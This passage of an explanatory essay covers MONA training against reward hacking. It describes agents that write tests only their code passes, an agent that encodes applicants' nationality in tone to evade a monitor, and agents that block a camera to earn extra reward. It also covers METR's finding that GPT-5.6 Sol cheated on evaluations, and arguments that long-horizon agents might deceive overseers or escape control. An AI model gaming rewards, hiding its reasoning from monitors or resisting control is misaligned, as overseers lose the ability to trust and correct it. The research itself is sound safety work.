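Ordinary training favours trivial tests, but MONA favours strict ones and then trains the model to write code that passes them, so the probability of passing can rise above 0.6. Better coding would lead ordinary training to favour strict tests only if the code passed them more than 92% of the time. Giving the overseer's score a weight above 0.5 would also lead it to favour strict tests, but designers who didn't know about the problem would have no reason to choose such a weight.

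Scoring each step is therefore not enough if training still adds up the scores. Even with MONA, the model can use a single-step hack in this task by writing good tests and then code that works only for the tested inputs. The length penalty discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect.

### Concealed nationality and a blocked camera

In another task, Gemini summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The designers did not want Gemini to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

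The MONA agent reached about that score, but the ordinarily trained agent exceeded it. The ordinary agent described English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, then based its decisions on that tone. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

In one run reported in *MONA Three Month Later*, the agent was accidentally rewarded for mentioning nationality but still concealed it. The paper suggests that Gemini's earlier safety training had made open mentions rare, so reinforcement learning found the hidden method first. An agent may therefore conceal something even when mentioning it isn't penalised.

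The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 squares where an agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so an agent that pushes in both boxes earns at least 1.5 points, more than any agent can earn with one.

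An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the original experiment's published data. With PPO, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera, so it does more than steer exploration away from the hack.

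A longer horizon does not always produce a higher return, even as measured by the flawed reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The best path looks better over one step or all three, but worse over two.

### Good plans that the overseer does not recognise

MONA's main drawback is that the agent gives up good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. In take-or-invest, suppose the overseer's approval is the discounted reward they expect to follow an action. An overseer who knows the size and timing of the later reward gives "invest" an approval of 8.1, and the agent invests. An overseer who doesn't know about the later reward gives "invest" an approval of 0, and the agent takes the reward of 1 instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover the later reward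 by trying "invest".

If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA can find an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, assuming training works perfectly. The second case is the same one-step improvement as in the experiments with recorded data, so MONA can do better than behavioural cloning but may not match full reinforcement learning.

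Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) was less sure, because commentators seemed to understand the move once they had seen it. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner expects such agents could become much better than their overseers, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had.

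Overseers could account for longer-term effects by waiting to see what happens before giving approval, but then the hacking can return. In the loan task, the experimenters tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed model that read the summary, and the agent learned to influence those decisions through its tone. A prediction market could cause the same problem if traders foresaw a high reward and the overseer didn't know that it depended on nationality. If approval comes from the real outcome of the whole attempt, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

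### Criticisms and follow-up work

Filan questioned why MONA should avoid trivial tests when they are just as correct as strict ones. Lindner replied that the Gemini rater probably gave thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The experimenters had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. If both sets of tests scored 0.9 in the example, MONA would not favour either, and the result would depend on the model's existing tendencies. MONA removes the extra reward for trivial tests, but a preference for strict ones has to come from elsewhere, such as the rater.

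Filan also raised Richard Ngo's 2020 argument against myopic training, which is that an overseer who imagines where a plan leads can misjudge the outcome. For example, an overseer might approve the opening of a book because it seems likely to sell well, without noticing that the book will be propaganda. Lindner agreed that a harmful long-term plan could score highest under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it because every preparatory step would have to earn approval. They agreed that the most dangerous overseer is one who can foresee a high reward but not the harm behind it, though they differed on how likely this is.

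The experiments are also artificial. Lindner said that nobody trying to build a good coding agent would set up the task this way, and that realistic tests were the most important next step. In early versions of the coding task, the model did not learn to hack under either method, because it hardly ever tried to. An auction task in which agents could coordinate their bids was inconclusive, because ordinary training did not settle on the expected hack.

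Heath extended Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and hacking, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result shows that replacing a perfect overseer with a realistic one is a problem in itself, but it doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack.

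### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

Current models still exploit flaws in how people score them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. This is different from the horizon set by a discount factor.

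GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
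| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

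METR didn't compare training methods, so its results don't show that long-horizon training caused the cheating. METR thinks the prompts and task wording may also have contributed. But if developers used such tests as a reward and failed to detect the cheating, training would reinforce it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also warned that ordinary reinforcement learning against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection. METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents. Similarly, if future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

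### Regulating long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that ordinary safety testing will not be enough for capable agents that plan over long periods. An agent that maximises its future reward has an incentive to stop people from withholding that reward. If it is capable enough, it may do so by deceiving them or escaping their control. Agents with other long-term goals have a similar incentive, because people could interfere with those goals too.

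Tests may miss this danger because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Giving it that opportunity during a test would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

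Other proposals address some of the same concerns through different regulation. *Position* (2025) would base regulation on how autonomously agents act, rather than on the computing power behind them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* would make agents' behaviour visible and traceable before deciding on specific restrictions or liability rules. It suggests giving agents IDs, an idea from Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues. Kolt also co-wrote the proposal for the ban, so supporting one measure doesn't rule out supporting the other.

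MONA may be a technical alternative, since it lets an agent learn to follow a long plan without being rewarded in training for securing its own future reward. But developers who use MONA must expect a lower measured reward, so those who compete on that measure have a reason not to use it. This is an argument for some outside pressure, even if a ban goes too far.

A rule for "sufficiently capable" agents would also need a reliable way to measure capability. If a law set the limit at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it if cheating counted as success, but not if it counted as failure.

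METR's evaluation found cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, so testing can still uncover some undesirable tendencies. This doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues' claim, which concerns more capable agents. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, an ability that could make later tests less informative.
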